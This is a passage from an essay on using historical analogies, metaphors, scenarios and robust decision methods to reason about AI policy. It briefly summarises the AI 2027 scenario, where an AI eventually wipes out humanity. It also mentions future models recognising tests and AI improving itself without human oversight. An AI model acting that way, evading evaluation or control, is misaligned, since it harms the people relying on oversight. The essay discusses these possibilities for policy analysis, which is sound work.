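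People also know a good deal about regulating technology. Brookings points out that governments regulated what railways charged and how safe their workers were, rather than the tracks and switches. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped write rules for electrical wiring and paid for a laboratory to test devices. Either approach could be applied to AI without assuming that AI will spread as slowly as railways or electricity. Speed is still a problem, as Brookings concedes, because the law had time to catch up with the spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe.

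### Listing likenesses and differences

The historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt taught government officials at Harvard how to use history. Their method, from *Thinking in Time* (1986), has three main steps:

1. Sort what you believe about the present situation into what you know, what is unclear and what you are only presuming.
2. Write down the past cases that come to mind.
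3. List how each case is like the present and how it differs, before drawing any lesson from it.

One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a virus that resembled the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Officials remembered 1918, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December after vaccinating more than 40 million Americans, partly because some of them had developed a paralysing illness. A list of similarities and differences between 1976 and 1918 would have included the type of virus as a similarity. The differences would have included that the virus had not spread beyond one army base and that doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many people in 1918.

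The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found a more damaging example in the decision to send American troops to fight in Vietnam. The Rockefeller Foundation also notes that in 1965 Lyndon Johnson's government largely debated which past case Vietnam resembled. The Munich agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, suggested that giving in would lead to a bigger war. The Korean War suggested that American troops could save the South, but that attacking the North too hard might bring in China.

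In *Analogies at War* (1992), Khong argues that the comparison with Korea had the most influence on American policy in Vietnam. That comparison helps explain why Johnson chose a large ground force and gradual bombing rather than withdrawal or a much harsher attack. But South Korea had faced an invasion across a border, while South Vietnam also faced an insurgency from within and had a far weaker government. George Ball, a senior diplomat, pointed out such differences at the time and preferred a comparison with France, which had lost to the same enemy in 1954. Khong thinks most officials ignored him for ordinary psychological reasons, since people choose past cases by their surface features and then interpret new information to fit.

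A list of differences between two cases is useful only with some account of which ones matter, because anyone can find enough differences to dismiss a case they dislike. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, compared France in Vietnam in 1954 with the United States there in 1965. He decided that the differences mattered more than the similarities, because France had been fighting to keep a colony and its public was divided. Neustadt and May treat his memo as a way of dodging an awkward comparison.

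The forum post *Analogy bank for AI safety* gives a simple argument to practise on: AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it too. Companies make money from both products and would rather not find harms. But governments acted on cigarettes after researchers had followed large numbers of smokers for years, and nobody has comparable evidence about the worst risks from AI. That difference defeats the argument if regulation should wait for proof of harm, but hardly matters if the reason for regulating cigarettes is that we can't trust companies to judge the safety of what they sell.

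### One comparison for each question

People can use different comparisons for different questions about AI instead of choosing one. The post *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* compares AI with dangerous diseases one feature at a time. It notes, for example, that countries have mandatory standards for reporting diseases and well-known bodies that receive the reports. Disease control could therefore be a useful model for reporting AI incidents, even if it is a poor model for AI risk in general.

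To use this method, we split a large question into smaller ones and look for a past case in which the same cause was at work. We also write down what would break the link. For four of the main questions about AI, the result might look like this:

| Question | Best source case | Shared cause | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast will firms reorganise? | American factories switching to electric motors | The largest gains come after a firm redesigns its work | AI does most of the redesigning |
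| Can rivals verify a treaty? | Attempts to control atomic energy after 1945 | Inspections can expose secrets, but some key materials are hard to make | Inspectors can count chips but can't tell what the models can do |
| Who loses income? | British hand-loom weavers | One machine raises a trade's pay, then another takes over its work | AI also takes the new jobs that automation creates |
| What happens when AI does AI research? | None | – | – |

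Several past cases look as if they might fit the last question:

- **Computers that help to design computers.** Engineers have relied on them for decades, but people still set the pace.
- **A nuclear chain reaction.** It feeds on itself, but a neutron in the eightieth generation is no better at splitting uranium than one in the first.
- **Population growth before industry.** The loop between food, people and ideas is the closest case, but each new person was about as clever as the last and took many years to grow up.

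None of these cases involved a product that took over the work of improving itself and became better at that work as it improved. Population growth shows that economic growth can drive further growth for a long time, but we can't infer from it how fast AI research would go.

The gap in the last row also weakens the other three rows. An AI that can do AI research might be good enough to redesign a firm. A treaty that lets one side cheat for six months might be safe if AI improves slowly but worthless if it improves very fast. People can also still choose the case they like best for each row, though the method makes them say what they think the shared cause is.

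### Do metaphors change people's minds?

Comparisons may also influence people who never use them as arguments. In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas catalogued 55 comparisons for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorts them into five groups:

- what AI is, such as a brain, an alien or a black box
- how it works, such as a pattern-matcher or an evolutionary process
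- how we relate to it, such as a tool, an animal or a slave
- what people use it for, such as a weapon or the new electricity
- its side effects, such as pollution or a global catastrophe

Each comparison makes some policies seem more natural than others. If we think of AI as a product, product safety law seems the obvious approach, but it may miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model. If we think of AI as a black box, we may worry that nobody can explain its decisions and forget that people chose to use it.

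The best-known evidence that metaphors affect policy views comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), in which people read a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Some read that crime was a beast and others that it was a virus. Changing this one word made the first group more likely to suggest catching and jailing criminals, and the second more likely to suggest reforms such as reducing poverty. When asked what had influenced them, people pointed to the crime figures, which were the same in both versions.

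Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that simply called crime a problem. They found no effect of the metaphor in four experiments, the last designed to be large enough to detect a small effect. Reading about crime made people favour tougher enforcement whichever word they saw. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, again found an effect, and FORRT's record of replications, *Metaphors We Think With*, lists a successful one in German. The effect is probably real in some conditions but not large. Maas notes that most people in the 2011 study wanted a law-and-order response even when the text called crime a virus.

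There is less evidence about AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports a survey experiment in which people who saw AI presented as social progress supported it more than people who saw it presented as Pandora's box. Pictures made no difference, even those of menacing AIs from films. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, recommends saying that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases. In its surveys, these metaphors improved people's understanding of bias or harm. The surveys covered 7,867 American adults and also asked about specific policies, according to the institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The guide reports no change in support for those policies from either metaphor.

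Information can have a clearer effect than wording. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that positive messages about AI's effects on the environment reduced support for regulation. Those messages made claims about the world, though, so people had more than wording to respond to.

Comparisons may matter more in court, where a judge has to fit a new technology into an existing legal category. American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may share some of that protection if the chatbot is like a search engine, but could be liable whenever the chatbot makes something up if it is more like an author. Maas doesn't think there is one correct metaphor for AI. He suggests asking what a metaphor leaves out, what follows from leaving it out, and which other metaphor someone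 could have used.

### Evidence from AI itself

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2024 that people should largely stop using analogies as arguments about AI risk. One popular analogy compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but could maul you when it grows up. Barnett asks why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. Both comparisons illustrate possible outcomes without showing that those outcomes are likely.

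He doesn't object to analogies that only explain an idea. He also accepts past cases as evidence if someone has searched for all the relevant ones, not just those that support their view. But he would rather discuss AI systems directly. Unlike wild chimpanzees, these systems learn from human writing, have developers who can test and change them, and have customers who want systems they can trust.

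Direct evidence has been useful for short-term forecasts, where AI's recent pace of progress was a better guide than its earlier pace. We can also measure how long a task AI can complete, or how much of a company's research it does, without deciding what AI resembles.

For longer forecasts, we have to extend the evidence to systems that don't exist yet. Suppose a company tests today's model 1,000 times and it never disobeys. This shows only that its failure rate in similar situations is probably below about 0.3%. If people use it a million times a day, it could still fail about 3,000 times a day. To conclude that a model built in 2030 will be safe, the company must also assume that it will resemble today's model in whatever caused the good behaviour, so this too is an argument by analogy, from today's model to the future one.

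Today's AI is a much closer analogue of future AI than a chimpanzee is, but findings about it may still not apply to later models, which might recognise tests more easily or learn in a different way. One reader replied to Barnett that Barnett's own expectations also depended on intuition, because he had no detailed model of how future AI would work. Access to direct evidence is also uneven. Rosen complains that governments can see little of the most advanced models, especially those that companies haven't released.

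### Models and scenarios

A causal model can help extend the evidence because it states which causes are supposed to produce which effects. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far to trust such reasoning, but when a model is written down, critics can at least find the step they reject. A scenario turns the model into a story with dates and events. Its writers start from present facts, decide what each development would cause next, and check that the numbers are consistent.

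*AI 2027* is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, AI has made the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster, and AI later takes over the research. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the company races ahead and its AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control. Because the scenario gives dates and figures, Todd could later compare it with what happened.

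Details make a story easier to check, but they can also make it seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second. The second can't be more likely, because it requires both the break and an invasion. But the invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

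Readers of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake. When it came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a median date of 2028 for AGI, and his co-authors expected AGI later. Even they did not think this particular story was likely to come true on schedule.

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, tested how American state legislators responded to different ways of presenting AI, and found that stories persuaded them as much as expert information did. A vivid scenario might therefore lead legislators to prepare for a danger whether it is real or merely easy to picture.

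One protection is to write several scenarios that begin the same way but depend on different causes. In another version of OpenBrain's story, for instance, AI could write excellent research code, but the experiments might need so much computing power that progress hardly sped up. Readers could then argue about computing power instead of which ending seems more believable.

### Policies for several futures

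A government may be able to choose a good policy without knowing which scenario is right. Researchers at RAND developed a method for this called *robust decision-making*, which water agencies have used to plan for climate change. Planners start with possible policies and test each one against many futures, often simulating thousands on a computer. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails badly, change the policy to reduce the damage, and test it again.

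The example below has only two futures, with invented scores from 0 (terrible) to 10 (excellent). A policy's *regret* in a given future is how far its score falls below the best score in that future.

| Policy | AI advances slowly and is easy to control | AI advances fast and is hard to control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no new rules | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Tightly restrict AI development now | 3 | 9 | 7 |
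| Hire inspectors, require incident reports and prepare emergency powers | 8 | 6 | 3 |

The third policy is close to the best in both futures, though it is the best in neither. It also has the highest average score if the chance of the fast future is between 25% and 62.5%. An official who gave that future a 30% chance and one who gave it a 60% chance could therefore agree on what to do. Hiring technical staff is a realistic example of such a policy. Rosen thinks governments lack the capacity to oversee AI, and expertise would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be normal.

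The method can't remove every disagreement, because the result depends on the scores. If inspectors and emergency powers would do little against AI that is hard to control, the third policy might score 1 in the fast future instead of 6. Its largest regret would then be 8, and tight restrictions would look better. Narayanan and Kapoor would still object to those restrictions, because they think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The result also depends on which futures someone has thought of.

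Another objection is that looking only at the largest regret ignores probabilities. Someone who gave the fast future a 5% chance would expect an average score of 9.5 from making no new rules and 7.9 from the third policy. They could reasonably ask why they should give up so much to prepare for something so unlikely. One could answer that they have too little reason to trust the 5% estimate, or that some losses are too large to risk.

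### What would change your mind?

A government can also start with one policy and decide beforehand what would make it switch. Neustadt and May call this "Alexander's question", after Russell Alexander, a public health expert who advised on the swine flu programme. At a meeting in March 1976, he asked what new evidence would make his colleagues drop the plan to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. They did not settle on an answer.

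Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies:

| What to watch | Sign that the pattern continues | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Simple trends still predict how well models perform | Predictions suddenly fail in many areas |
| Self-improvement | People still oversee how AI improves | AI substantially improves itself without oversight |
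| Safety rules | Audits and incident reports reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data still limit progress | Those limits disappear |
| Society | Jobs, schools and laws adapt within years | Changes overwhelm them within months |

These are sensible things to watch, but people could argue for years about whether AI had passed them. At Anthropic, AI already does about a quarter of the research and development with only high-level supervision. One person might call that substantial self-improvement, and another might say people are still in charge.

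A more useful test would include a number and a date. Someone who expects AI to follow the usual pattern might write that they will change their mind if the share at Anthropic passes 75% by the end of 2027 and AI progress at least doubles in speed. Someone who expects a break might agree to reconsider if the share passes 75% without progress speeding up. Both would then learn something from the same result. Narayanan's exception for a "discontinuity" would be easier to test if he gave figures like these.

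The evidence must also arrive early enough to be useful. If a government needs two years to hire and train inspectors, even a clear warning six months before a disaster would be too late. The advisers faced this problem in 1976. Storing the vaccine would have spared people its side effects, but some officials feared that if the virus returned, it would spread faster than doctors could vaccinate.
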